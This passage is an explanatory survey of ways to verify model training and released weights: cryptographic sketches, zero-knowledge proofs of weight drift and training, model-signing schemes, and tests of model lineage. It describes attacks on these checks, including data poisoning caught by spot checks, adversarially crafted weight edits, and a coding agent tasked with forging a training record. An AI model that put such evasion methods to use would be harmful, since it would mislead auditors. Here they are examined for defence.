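The trainer may control the training script, the data, the memory and the storage, but must not control the small program that signs the records. To protect this program, Liu and Sharma assume in their proofs a secure method such as a zkVM, a virtual machine that produces cryptographic evidence that it ran a program correctly. Their practical implementation instead uses an obfuscated program, which is faster. They assume that a trainer can't forge its behaviour, extract its code or alter it without detection.

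They don't claim that the obfuscated program is completely secure, and they didn't commission a full security audit. They gave a packaged copy to a coding agent running the AI model Kimi K3 and asked it to produce a convincing false record. The agent had not succeeded after eight hours. This is a useful test, but much weaker evidence than an audit by experienced attackers.

The proofs also assume the signing program ensures that each update starts with exactly the weights the previous one produced. The sketch alone can't establish this, because some changes to the weights between updates would not alter the sketch. The verifier must also know the initial state. It must count an abandoned run as a failure, because otherwise a trainer could repeat a dishonest run until the random checks happened to miss every bad update.

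Even with these assumptions, the guarantee against an invisible change is weak. Suppose a model has 2.02 billion parameters, its matrices have 4,096 columns, and the sketch uses 41 directions, or 1% of the number of columns. An invisible change to one row must alter at least 42 weights. If the software replays the update, the one parameter it chooses at random may have only about a 1 in 48 million chance of being an altered weight. Since the software replays only 1% of updates, the guaranteed chance of detection is about 1 in 4.8 billion.

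A change to every row would alter at least 1% of the weights and raise the guaranteed chance of detection to about 1 in 10,000 for each update. Comparing all the weights during a replay would catch any wrong result in an update that the software selects. This would use more memory, because the system discards the old weights and recovers them for a replay by subtracting the update from the new weights. Rounding can make that subtraction inexact, as it can when an auditor removes a merged adapter.

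### Tests up to 2 billion parameters

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For a 2.02-billion-parameter model split between two GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much GPU memory. The system keeps the delay small partly by copying data while the GPUs wait to communicate with each other.

They also changed the training data by substituting, adding or removing sequences. With 1% of updates checked, the system caught nearly every attack that was large enough to poison a model, according to earlier research. It also detected added data much more reliably than the test by Choi and colleagues, which looks for signs that a model has recently trained on the declared examples. As with other spot checks, it would still usually miss an attack confined to a few updates.

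In tests on a 100-million-parameter model, the sketch detected random changes to the weights almost every time. It missed some very small changes confined to particular parts of the model, but these had almost no effect on its predictions.

These tests don't fully resolve the problem of rounding. Liu and Sharma compared the projected numbers with a relative tolerance of 0.00001 to decide whether the sketch had detected a change. But the published algorithm hashes the projected numbers without rounding them, and nobody can compare two digests within a tolerance. A verifier using different hardware might therefore reject an honest checkpoint. The security proof assumes exact arithmetic, so only the experiments address rounding.

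In the hardest test, the attacker knew $Q$, which the record discloses. Liu and Sharma started with an honest 100-million-parameter model and searched for altered weights that would change its outputs on chosen sequences while leaving its sketch and its outputs on other sequences almost the same. The sketch detected every attempt shown in their plots. Trying to preserve the sketch also made it harder to change the chosen outputs without disturbing the others.

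Some of these attempts were restricted to directions in which $DQ = 0$. In exact arithmetic, the sketch could not have detected them, so the detections must have depended on rounding or some other detail of the implementation. The result is encouraging for the attacks tested, but it doesn't show that every such attack would fail. The ordinary hash of a released checkpoint covers every weight, so it doesn't have this gap.

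## What can be certified when the weights are allowed to change?

A matching hash certifies that two sets of weights are equal, but most fine-tuning is supposed to change them. A developer may instead promise to keep the change small, to merge only a rank-8 adapter, or to alter no more than 1,000 parameters. An auditor can't check such promises with hashes, because permitted and forbidden changes both produce a mismatch. An auditor who holds both sets of weights can measure the change. If the developer won't release the weights, it can, in principle, give the auditor a cryptographic proof that the change keeps the promise.

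### Norm, rank and sparsity

Let $W_0$ be a weight matrix before fine-tuning, $W^*$ the same matrix afterwards, and $D = W^* - W_0$ the drift. The Frobenius norm of $D$ is the L2 distance between the two matrices. Its rank is the smallest number of column-times-row products that sum to $D$. A rank-8 LoRA adapter adds at most eight such products. The sparsity of $D$ is the number of entries that changed.

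Consider three possible changes to a 2×2 matrix:

$$D_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad D_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad D_3 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Change | Norm | Rank | Changed entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $D_1$ | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| $D_2$ | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| $D_3$ | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

All three changes move the weights equally far, but a limit of rank 1 rules out $D_2$, and a limit of two changed entries rules out $D_1$. Neither limit restricts the size of the change; for example, multiplying $D_1$ by 1,000 leaves its rank at 1.

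Rounding can change the rank. If the last entry of $D_1$ becomes 0.41, the second row is no longer exactly twice the first, and the rank rises to 2. Merging a rank-8 adapter into bf16 weights rounds millions of entries this way, so the stored difference usually has a rank much higher than 8. An auditor with both matrices can apply SVD to the difference and look for eight large singular values followed by many tiny ones.

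A developer who won't hand over the weights could let a TEE read both models, one matrix at a time, and sign the measurements. The auditor would then have to trust the hardware.

### Distance in weights and change in output

The norm is the easiest of these measures to compute, but it ignores the direction of the change. Nagaraj tested how much direction matters using the same toy classifier with 24 parameters as in the hash-chain experiment. One change followed the gradient of the loss. The other had the same norm but was at right angles to the gradient. Nagaraj then compared the classifier's output probabilities before and after each change on 80 fixed inputs, using the KL divergence:

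$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

Here $p(y)$ and $q(y)$ are the probabilities of output $y$ before and after the change. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. The table gives the total over the 80 inputs.

| Norm of the change | KL, at right angles to the gradient | KL, along the gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
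| 0.1 | 0.0085 | 0.0194 | 2.28 |
| 0.3 | 0.0764 | 0.1764 | 2.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.2114 | 0.4935 | 2.33 |
| 1.0 | 0.8371 | 2.0040 | 2.39 |

Changes of equal norm therefore had effects that differed by more than a factor of two. Nagaraj concludes that auditors should track the divergence instead of the distance, but cautions that the ratio depends on the model, the inputs and the chosen direction.

The same figures also show that the norm is informative. Making the change ten times larger increased the divergence about a hundredfold in both directions, so size mattered much more than direction in this test. Moving in the direction at right angles still affected the outputs, since it keeps the loss level only for very small steps. A large model may have directions with far less effect, but a test on 24 parameters can't show how much less.

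### Proving a limit on hidden weights

Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, propose proofs that the drift stays within a stated norm, rank or sparsity. Their setting has three parties:

- A trusted provider releases a base model with a commitment to its weights.
- An untrusted fine-tuner changes the model, then publishes a commitment to the new weights and a proof.
- A verifier, such as a regulator, sets the limits and checks the proof against the two commitments.

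The proofs are meant to be zero-knowledge, meaning that they convince the verifier that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. An ordinary SHA-256 digest is awkward here because a proof about the weights would also have to cover every step of computing the hash. Shang and colleagues use commitments whose algebraic structure makes it easier to prove statements about sums and products of the hidden numbers.

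The verifier limits how much each block of parameters, usually one matrix, may change. For a language model, it could set a maximum rank for the change to each attention matrix, a maximum norm for the change to each feedforward layer, and a maximum number of changed rows in the embedding. A protected tensor would be a block that may not change at all. The verifier should also check that the blocks cover every parameter, since the fine-tuner could freely change any tensor left out.

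### The norm proof and its error

For a limit $\epsilon$ on the norm, the proof works as follows:

1. The fine-tuner commits to the new weights.
2. The two parties derive $m$ random lists of +1s and −1s, each with one sign for every weight in the block.
3. For each list, the fine-tuner multiplies every entry of $D$ by its sign and adds up the results. The total is a projection, $z_i$.
4. The fine-tuner commits to each $z_i$ and proves that it comes from the committed weights.
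5. The fine-tuner proves that every $z_i$ lies between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, without revealing it.

This resembles the random sketches described earlier, except that the projections may change by a limited amount. Shang and colleagues set

$$m = \left\lceil \frac{4}{\epsilon^2} \ln \frac{1}{\delta} \right\rceil, \qquad \tau = \epsilon \sqrt{2 \ln \frac{2m}{\delta}}$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of error. Their theorem states that if the verifier accepts, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the norm is at most

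$$\epsilon \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{\ln(1/\delta)}}$$

With $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, these formulas give 19 projections, a threshold of about 4.06 and a guaranteed maximum norm of about 1.34. Suppose the fine-tuner changes only one weight, by adding 3 to it. The norm of the change is 3, more than twice the guaranteed maximum. Only one entry contributes to each projection, so every projection is 3 or −3, and both are within the threshold. The verifier always accepts, so the theorem is false as stated.

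The error is in the full proof in the paper's appendix. Shang and colleagues start from a standard result that a small change is unlikely to produce a large projection. They need the converse, that a large change is unlikely to produce only small projections, but they bound that probability with the original result's formula. The original result does ensure that the verifier accepts an honest fine-tuner at least 99% of the time in this example.

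Changes spread over many weights can also pass. Their projections roughly follow a bell curve, so a change just above the guaranteed maximum of 1.34 would pass about 95% of the time. The Paley–Zygmund inequality, a standard bound on how often a random quantity is small, gives a valid guarantee with the same 19 projections, but raises the maximum norm to about 9.2.

A better test would limit the average of the squared projections, whose expected value equals the squared norm. For the change of 3 in one weight, this average is 9, above the permitted 1. The number of projections should also not depend on $\epsilon$, because under the present formula, changing the units so that $\epsilon$ is 10 instead of 1 reduces the number of projections from 19 to one.

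Even with a valid theorem, an error probability of 1% would be too high if the fine-tuner could retry in private, which could happen if software derives the random signs by hashing the commitments. The fine-tuner could then get new signs by changing the random string in its commitment. A cheat with a 1% chance of success per attempt would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. The verifier should choose the signs after receiving the commitment, or the error probability should be so small that cheating would almost certainly fail even after as many retries as the fine-tuner could run.

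### The low-rank and sparse proofs

The low-rank proof represents a matrix as a polynomial, with one term for each entry. Row and column numbers, starting from 0, become the powers of $X$ and $Y$. Multiplying $D_1$ by ten to get whole numbers gives

$$P(X, Y) = 1 + 2Y + 2X + 4XY = (1 + 2X)(1 + 2Y)$$

The polynomial splits into one factor in $X$ and one in $Y$ because $D_1$ has rank 1. A matrix of rank at most $r$ gives a sum of at most $r$ such products. The fine-tuner commits to the factors as well as the two models. The verifier then picks random values for $X$ and $Y$, and the fine-tuner reveals the value of each committed polynomial at that point. If the verifier picks $X = 3$ and $Y = 5$, both sides of the equation equal 77.

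Suppose the true change was $D_2$, whose polynomial is $3 + 4XY$, but the fine-tuner committed to the factors for $D_1$. The polynomial for $D_2$ equals 63 at the same point, so the verifier rejects the proof. Two different polynomials can agree at some points, but the verifier is very unlikely to pick such a point. The arithmetic uses whole numbers modulo a prime $q$ of about 256 bits, so for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix the chance is at most $8190/q$, or less than $2^{-243}$.

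This argument is much stronger than the one for the norm, but it requires the difference between the encoded weights to have an exact rank of at most $r$. Rounding would usually make an ordinary bf16 merge fail the test. The verifier also learns the value of the new model's polynomial at one point. Someone could use this value, as they could a plain digest, to confirm a guess about the hidden weights, so a fully zero-knowledge version would have to hide it too.

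In the sparse proof, the fine-tuner claims that at most $k$ weights changed. It commits to a list of 0s and 1s that marks the changed weights, and to the claimed change in every weight. It then proves that the list marks at most $k$ weights and that every unmarked weight has a claimed change of zero.

To check that there are no other changes, the verifier picks a random multiplier for each weight. The fine-tuner then proves that the actual changes between the two committed models, each times its weight's multiplier, add up to the same total as the claimed changes times their multipliers. If the true change was $D_2$ but the fine-tuner declared only the 0.3, the totals would differ by 0.4 times the last multiplier, so they would agree only if that multiplier were zero, which has probability $1/q$.

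The verifier doesn't learn which weights changed. A limit of 1,000 changes across the whole model therefore doesn't protect any particular tensor, unless the verifier makes that tensor a separate block with a limit of zero.

### The GPT-2 prototype and the lower bound

Shang and colleagues tested a prototype on GPT-2, which they divided into 73 blocks. The combined proof was 1.7 MB and took about six minutes to produce and 10.5 milliseconds to verify. These figures show that such proofs can be practical for a small language model, but they don't fix the norm proof. The corrected test might need more projections and therefore take longer.

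They also argue that proofs can be this short only because the permitted changes have some structure. For example, if a change without structure may affect any weights, up to a fixed fraction of all $n$, they claim that the proof's length must grow in proportion to $n$ to withstand a cheat with unlimited computing power.

The argument uses a problem in which Alice and Bob each hold a string of $n$ bits. The strings differ either in at most $t$ places or in at least $3t$, and Alice may send Bob a single message to help him decide which. Shang and colleagues state that the message must have length proportional to $n$. If short proofs existed, Alice could treat the strings as two models and send Bob a short proof that they were close, which would contradict this requirement.

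The argument has two problems. The sender needs both models to produce the proof, but each person has only one string. Alice and Bob can also solve the problem with a much shorter message. Suppose their strings differ in either at most 10% or at least 30% of positions. They agree on 100 random positions, Alice sends her bits at those positions, and Bob counts the differences. If he guesses "close" for 20 or fewer and "far" otherwise, he will be right at least 98% of the time, however long the strings are. A similar bound may hold for finer distinctions, but the argument doesn't establish it.

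The claim also doesn't apply to ordinary cryptographic proofs, which only have to withstand cheaters with realistic computing power. One general-purpose proof that the paper uses for comparison, from a system called Groth16, is only 192 bytes long. Structure can still make a proof much easier to produce.

### Proofs of training

The proofs above compare two models without showing how the fine-tuner got from one to the other. The fine-tuner could have edited the weights by hand. A zero-knowledge proof of training supports the stronger claim that running a declared algorithm on committed data produced the committed model. It can cover every step without revealing the weights or the data, and the verifier doesn't need a trusted chip or enough computing power to repeat the run. As with replay, the data could still be poisoned.

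The trainer first rewrites the computation as equations, called constraints, over whole numbers modulo a prime. The proof shows that the hidden numbers satisfy all the constraints. Each training step adds constraints for running the model, computing the gradients and updating the weights. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), Garg and colleagues introduced the idea of a zero-knowledge proof of training, and a later system called Kaizen improved how proofs of many steps combine. In another system, ZKAudit, the developer proves the training once, and auditors can then ask for proofs of other properties of the committed model and data.

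In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compare the resources needed by these systems and by Confidential-DPproof, which proves that a model was trained with a stated level of privacy. They ran Garg and colleagues' software but took the other figures from the original papers, so the measurements come from different hardware.

| System | Model | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to verify |
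|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression | 1,000 | 10 minutes, plus 1 hour to commit | 30 s |
| Confidential-DPproof | Logistic regression | 41,000 | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| ZKAudit | Image classifier | 3.5 million | 328 s per step | 0.006 s |
| Kaizen | Image classifier | 10.1 million | 882 s per step | 0.13 s |

At Kaizen's speed, proving 10,000 training steps one after another would take 102 days for a model far smaller than GPT-2. Verification is still fast because the proof is short, except in Confidential-DPproof, where the verifier has to take part throughout.

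Proving only the training of an adapter takes less computation, since the base model doesn't change. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports an average of 16.8 seconds per step for a rank-8 adapter and 31.2 seconds for rank 16, with 2,048 tokens per step. An epoch of 10,000 steps at rank 8 would still need about 47 hours of proving on one machine. The final proof was 4.1 MB and took 0.18 seconds to verify on a laptop.

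If the only promise is that the base model stays frozen, comparing hashes takes far less computation than any of these proofs. A proof of training is useful when the auditor also needs to know where the permitted changes came from and can't see the training data.

### Proving the result instead

Liang and colleagues have the trainer prove how well the finished model performs, which avoids the computation needed to prove each training step. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the model's loss in predicting text, and an acceptable range. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test text, so the trainer cannot tune the model to the test. The trainer then runs the model on this text and proves the result without revealing the weights.

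The amount of computation doesn't depend on the length of the training run. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 512 tokens of text, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds, plus 138 to 206 seconds to commit to the weights. The proving time for a 13-billion-parameter model is 131 seconds. Liang and colleagues got these figures by timing the main operations separately on artificial data, estimating some of the times from measurements at other sizes, and adding up the results for each model, rather than by timing complete proofs.

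This kind of proof suits promises about results. For example, the trainer could prove that a fine-tuned model has a lower loss on medical text than a committed earlier version. Despite the name, which stands for "proof of training", the proof doesn't show how the trainer produced the weights or how far they moved. It also uses a copy of the model with its weights converted to whole numbers, so the auditor would need some way to connect this copy to the released model.

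### A proposal for the largest models

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a system for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. It is a design with cost estimates, and nobody has yet built the whole system. It would work as follows:

1. Before training, the trainer publishes a digest that covers the model's architecture, the dataset and the initial weights.
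2. At each step, the trainer's GPUs compute Merkle roots of six tensors in every layer and add them to a hash chain.
3. Separate devices hash the data passing between the trainer's machines. Without these, the trainer could invent consistent records of a run that never took place.
4. After the relevant part of the chain is fixed, the auditor chooses a step, a tensor and some random entries.
5. The trainer repeats the step and passes the requested numbers to a zkVM, which proves that they match the published roots and that the arithmetic is correct.

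Most earlier systems convert the model's numbers to a fixed-point format, so they prove a slightly different computation from the one the GPU performed. This design instead represents the GPU's own floating-point operations, including rounding, as constraints. The original training run must therefore be exactly reproducible.

The system saves most of its work by sampling. One matrix multiplication in Llama 3.1 405B produces about 33.6 million entries, of which the zkVM would check 4,605. This reduces the work by a factor of about 7,300, and specialized arithmetic reduces it by another factor of about 11. If at least 1% of the entries are false, the probability of missing all of them is at most about $10^{-20}$, but the chance of catching a single false entry is only about 1 in 7,300. The auditor would also select only some of the training steps, so the spot-check formula for replay applies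 too. The guarantee is therefore weaker than a proof of every operation in every step.

The cost figures have different kinds of support:

| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from exact reproducibility | 1.6–8.2% | Reported for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs |
| Slowdown from hashing during training | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for optimized software |
| Total slowdown at 405 billion parameters | 2–10% | Projection from the figures above |
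| Constraints per multiplication and addition | About 90 | Estimate, with a range of 50–150 |
| Constraints to check one training step | 26 trillion | Calculation from that estimate |
| Time until a deployable proof of concept | About 36 months | Forecast |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume that 1,024 GPUs can prove a billion constraints per second. At that speed, checking one training step would take about seven hours. The trainer would also need to store 810 GB of weights for each step the auditor might choose, or 81 TB for a window of 100 steps. To answer questions about earlier steps, the trainer would have to keep more copies or repeat training from an older checkpoint.

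The projected slowdown applies to one way of dividing a model among GPUs. Another common method, which splits individual matrices, currently loses 64–89% of its communication speed when forced to give exact results. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems. They consider the riskiest to be proving the backward pass in the GPU's own number format, which they say nobody has done for a full language model. They aim to demonstrate this first on a transformer with at least a million parameters, and they acknowledge that a fundamental obstacle there would require them to redesign the system.

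Hardware faults are another difficulty. GPUs occasionally produce a wrong result without reporting an error, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would happen 100 to 1,000 times while training a 405-billion-parameter model. An exact check of an affected step could fail even if the trainer was honest. A dishonest trainer could also blame deliberate changes on such faults, and telling the two apart is an open problem.

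## How are released models signed and traced?

A developer can release a model with a signed manifest, a list of the model's files with the digest of each. Anyone who downloads the model can hash the files and check that they are the ones the developer signed. This takes far less computation than a replay or a proof of training, but it covers only the finished files.

### Signing and checking a release

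*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for such manifests, which the Open Source Security Foundation developed with several companies. For example, a model might consist of five weight files, a configuration file and a tokenizer. A developer who signs it through Sigstore would follow the first five steps below, and a user would follow the last.

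1. The signing program computes a digest of each file, for example with SHA-256.
2. It lists the file names and digests in a manifest with a fixed layout, so that the same files always give the same manifest.
3. The developer, or the automated training job, logs in to prove its identity. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that ties a signing key to that identity.
4. The program signs the manifest and saves the manifest, signature and certificate in a small file beside the model. The model's own files stay as they were.
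5. The program adds the signature and certificate to a public log and gets a proof that the log contains them.
6. After downloading the model, the user checks the certificate, the signature and the proof from the log, then hashes the files and compares the digests with the manifest.

The check passes only if every file matches. It covers the files on disk, not the copy of the weights that a server later loads into GPU memory.

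According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model, so it has normally expired by the time a user sees it. The log entry shows that the model was signed while the certificate was valid. A company can also watch the log for models signed in its name. A rogue employee could still sign an unapproved model, but doing so would leave a public record.

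Developers can use OMS without Sigstore by signing with an ordinary private key. Users then have to get the matching public key from a trusted source. Anyone who steals a long-lived key can sign altered models until the owner discovers the theft and warns users.

The user also has to specify whose signature to expect, because a program that accepted any valid signature would accept a model that an attacker had altered and signed under their own name. Sigstore's verification command takes the signer's identity and login provider as inputs.

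### What a signature leaves out

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, distinguishes three kinds of signed claim in its guidance. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) describes them as follows:

- An integrity claim gives the model's digest.
- A provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced the model.
- A property claim describes the model itself, such as its score on a benchmark.

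A signed claim can still be false. A basic OMS signature contains only an integrity claim, so it gives no information about the training data or which tensors the developer kept frozen. It also doesn't show that the signer trained the model, since anyone with a copy of the weights can sign them.

CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because a malicious insider could alter it before publication. If the model is signed again at publication and both signatures cover the same set of files, an auditor can compare the two manifests to find out whether anything changed in between.

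Signing eliminates the risk of a model hub altering a model only for users who insist on a valid signature from the right developer, so the guidance overstates its case when it says the risk has been "completely eliminated". A hub could delete the signature file, and users who didn't expect one wouldn't notice. It could also supply an old version of the model, whose signature is still valid. To detect this, users need to get the current version's digest from somewhere other than the hub.

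### File digests and tensor digests

Large models are usually split into several files. *ASCENT* (2026), a study of language models that read long texts, lists the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B as five weight files totalling 16.4 GB. For models of this size, CoSAI recommends a separate digest for each file, so a computer can hash the files in parallel and a user can check only the ones they need.

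Suppose a developer fine-tunes one tensor, stored in the third of five files. If the other four files have the same digests as before, their tensors are unchanged. But the third file's digest doesn't show which of its tensors changed. A separate digest for each tensor would show that only one did. The table compares the two methods for several changes to a release.

| Change | File digests | Tensor digests |
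|---|---|---|
| Training alters one tensor | One weight file differs | One tensor differs |
| The developer saves the same tensors in four files instead of five | The weight files differ | All match |
| The developer adds a note to one file's header | That file differs | All match |
| The developer replaces the tokenizer | The tokenizer file differs | All match |

Verifying that only part of a model changed usually requires tensor digests. File digests are enough if the tensors that should stay the same are in their own files and the developer doesn't change those files, as is usual when a developer releases an adapter without merging it into the base model.

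Tensor digests don't detect changes to other files, such as the tokenizer, so a release should have both tensor and file digests. A developer can list the tensor digests in a text file and include it in the release before signing, so that the OMS manifest covers the list too. A user still has to recompute the tensor digests to check them.

For extremely large files, CoSAI suggests hashing portions of each file separately. This narrows a change to a range of bytes, which the file's header can link to a tensor. However, a longer header shifts all later bytes, so most portions would have new digests even if the weights were the same.

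### Recording a model's origins

CoSAI describes three levels of signing. At the first level, the developer signs the model's files. At the second, the developer also links that signature to the signatures of the components used to build the model, including other models. The third level adds detailed claims in a standard form, which software can check against an organization's rules. For example, a company could automatically reject models trained on data it doesn't trust.

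The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), best known for signed records of how photos and videos were made, has a similar scheme for models. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* treats the materials used to make a model as "ingredients". The model's signed record contains a link to each ingredient and the ingredient's hash. A fine-tuned model or LoRA adapter has at least two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. The record for a checkpoint lists the previous checkpoint and the training data, so the records form a chain back to the start of training.

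The hashes identify the ingredients the developer names, but checking that the developer used them would still require a replay or a proof of training.

Developers also shouldn't copy the hashes in C2PA's examples. The sample records give the same hash for a model's architecture file, its parameter file and its dataset, so the hashes are evidently placeholders. One record labels the parameter file's hash as SHA-1, which is too weak against collisions for this purpose.

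### Who signs models?

*Position* reports that attackers have already exploited some weaknesses in the supply chain of open models. One risk the paper describes is that an attacker could replace a model with malware. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, April 2025) said that hubs such as Kaggle and Hugging Face gave users no indication that an uploaded model was the one its developers had meant to produce.

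NVIDIA has adopted signing most fully. It has included an OMS signature with every model of its own that it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to CoSAI guidance that an NVIDIA employee helped to edit. CoSAI calls NGC the first major hub to offer this.

Hugging Face records digests even for models without a signature. EleutherAI's page for Pythia-2.8B shows the weight file's SHA-256 digest, which comes from Git LFS, a system for storing large files. A user can check a download against this digest to detect damage in transit, but an attacker who controlled Hugging Face could replace both the file and its digest. The page also shows that a bot helped produce the file by converting the model to the safetensors format. A signature for the original weight file wouldn't have covered the converted one.

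Some researchers record the hashes of released models themselves. The software for *ASCENT* specifies the exact version of each model to download, hashes the weight files before loading them, and stops if a digest differs from the one on record. This protects the study from later changes to the files, but the researchers still have to trust the copy they recorded first.

### Identical checkpoints under different labels

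A valid digest isn't enough, as the corrupted checkpoints of Pythia-2.8B show. Xun found the corruption by comparing digests, and also cites a March 2026 report on EleutherAI's GitHub page that a user had found identical files for the early steps (0 to 6,300).

The table shows what *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* found in the three faulty generations of the model. Each generation has a standard version and one trained on deduplicated data, which is the dataset with repeated documents removed.

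| Generation | Standard version | Deduplicated version |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Every checkpoint is a copy of an earlier generation's final one | Same fault |
| 4 | All checkpoints are the same | No fault found |
| 5, in a single weight file | All checkpoints are the same | No fault found |
| 5, split into several files | Each checkpoint is a copy of the deduplicated one for the same step | No fault found |

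Two people who downloaded the same checkpoint of the fifth generation could therefore get different weights, depending on which files their software used. The split files would also pass a test that only requires every step to have a different digest. To catch them, an auditor has to compare their digests with those of the deduplicated model. A signature wouldn't have helped, because it would have been valid for whichever files EleutherAI signed. Li reports that EleutherAI was correcting the corrupt files.

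Even the healthy deduplicated version may be mislabeled. Li trained its published starting weights separately on the standard and deduplicated datasets. The standard data consistently produced weights closer to the published checkpoints. In the best reproduction, the L2 distance was 2.36 with standard data and 2.63 with deduplicated data. In a control test on the 70-million-parameter deduplicated model, the deduplicated data gave the closer match, as the model's label implies. Li calls this convincing but not conclusive evidence that EleutherAI trained the larger model on the wrong dataset.

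A digest of the data that the training software actually read would have exposed such a mistake. Hashing the weights couldn't have revealed it, and a signed record would have contained the same mistake if someone had entered the dataset's name by hand.

Comparing individual tensors can reveal other undocumented links. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) examined versions of Pythia-160M that were supposed to start from different random weights. At step 0, certain weights were about as far from the original model's as unrelated random weights are. By step 1, they exactly matched the original's, which suggests something had reset them. If the developers had published tensor digests for every checkpoint, anyone could have found this match without downloading the weights.

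### Adapters with the wrong base model

An adapter is meant to work with the base model it was trained on. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, in *Audit Before You Merge* (2026), found that this requirement is easy to miss when combining adapters from public hubs. They wanted to measure how much merging several adapters into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct damaged the model's existing abilities. Before merging, they made two checks:

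- The base model named in the adapter's settings had to be the one in the experiment.
- The adapter had to change the base model's weights by more than a trivial amount.

Of the two adapters that failed, one had been trained on a different base model and the other changed almost nothing, so a merge of four adapters that included it would have been in effect a merge of three. *Audit Before You Merge* attributes a difference of 12.4 percentage points in the results to the wrong base model. Aharon and colleagues report that, overall, including faulty adapters exaggerated the damage from merging by about 10 points, which is about as large as the effect they were trying to measure. With four adapters that passed both checks, simple merging lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 10.5 points.

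They also checked four public adapters for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. Two named a slightly different version of the base model. Those two adapters changed the weights substantially, so checking only the size of the change would have missed the mismatch.

The base-model check compares only names. It would reject an adapter trained on an identical copy of the base model under another name, and it would accept an adapter trained on a different model if its settings listed the expected name. If each adapter's record included a digest of its base model, as C2PA's guidance recommends, the check could compare digests instead, and the identical copy would pass. The training software should compute the digest from the weights it loads, since a person could enter the wrong one by mistake.

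### Recognising a fine-tuned descendant

A hash can't link a fine-tuned model to its parent, because even a slight change to the weights gives an unrelated digest. If the fine-tuner doesn't name the parent, an auditor has to compare the two models' weights. Cosine similarity often works, but someone trying to hide the connection can defeat it by shuffling the neurons in a layer. This moves many of the weights, but the model still computes the same function as long as the weights applied to those neurons' outputs are shuffled to match.

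Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, propose a test that shuffling doesn't affect. It relies on residual blocks, the parts of a network that calculate a correction and add it to their input. In a simple block, a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ turns the input into the values of the hidden neurons, and after a further operation, $W_{\text{out}}$ turns these into the correction. The test leaves out the operation in between and multiplies the two matrices:

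$$M = W_{\text{out}} W_{\text{in}}$$

Shuffling the neurons replaces $W_{\text{in}}$ with $PW_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ with $W_{\text{out}}P^T$, where $P$ is a matrix that reorders the neurons. Since $P^TP = I$, the product is the same as before:

$$(W_{\text{out}}P^T)(PW_{\text{in}}) = W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$$

Training tends to give $M$ a large component along the identity matrix $I$, even in unrelated models. The test removes this component by splitting the matrix into

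$$M = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(M)}{d} I + E$$

where $d$ is the number of rows and $\operatorname{tr}(M)$ is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The remainder, $E$, is more specific to each model.

For example, suppose that two unrelated models have these matrices:

$$M_1 = \begin{pmatrix} -3 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ 0 & -3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Their cosine similarity is 0.55, which might suggest a connection. Each has a trace of −4, so we subtract $-2I$ from both:

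$$E_1 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad E_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The cosine similarity of the remainders is 0, so the apparent connection came entirely from the shared component.

To compare two models, the test pairs up their blocks, calculates the cosine similarity of the remainders in each pair, and averages the results. A score near 1 suggests shared ancestry, and a score near 0 suggests independent training.

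Thakur and Khoury tried this on GPT-2-style models with about 30 million parameters. They compared three original models with their descendants, with independently trained models, and with distilled models, which start from new weights and learn to imitate another model's outputs.

| Model compared with the original | Pairs | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized | 6 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
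| Merged with a rank-8 LoRA adapter | 3 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Fine-tuned for one epoch | 3 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Pruned by 30–70% | 9 | 0.937 | 0.855 |
| Distilled | 3 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Independently trained | 21 | 0.003 | 0.000 |

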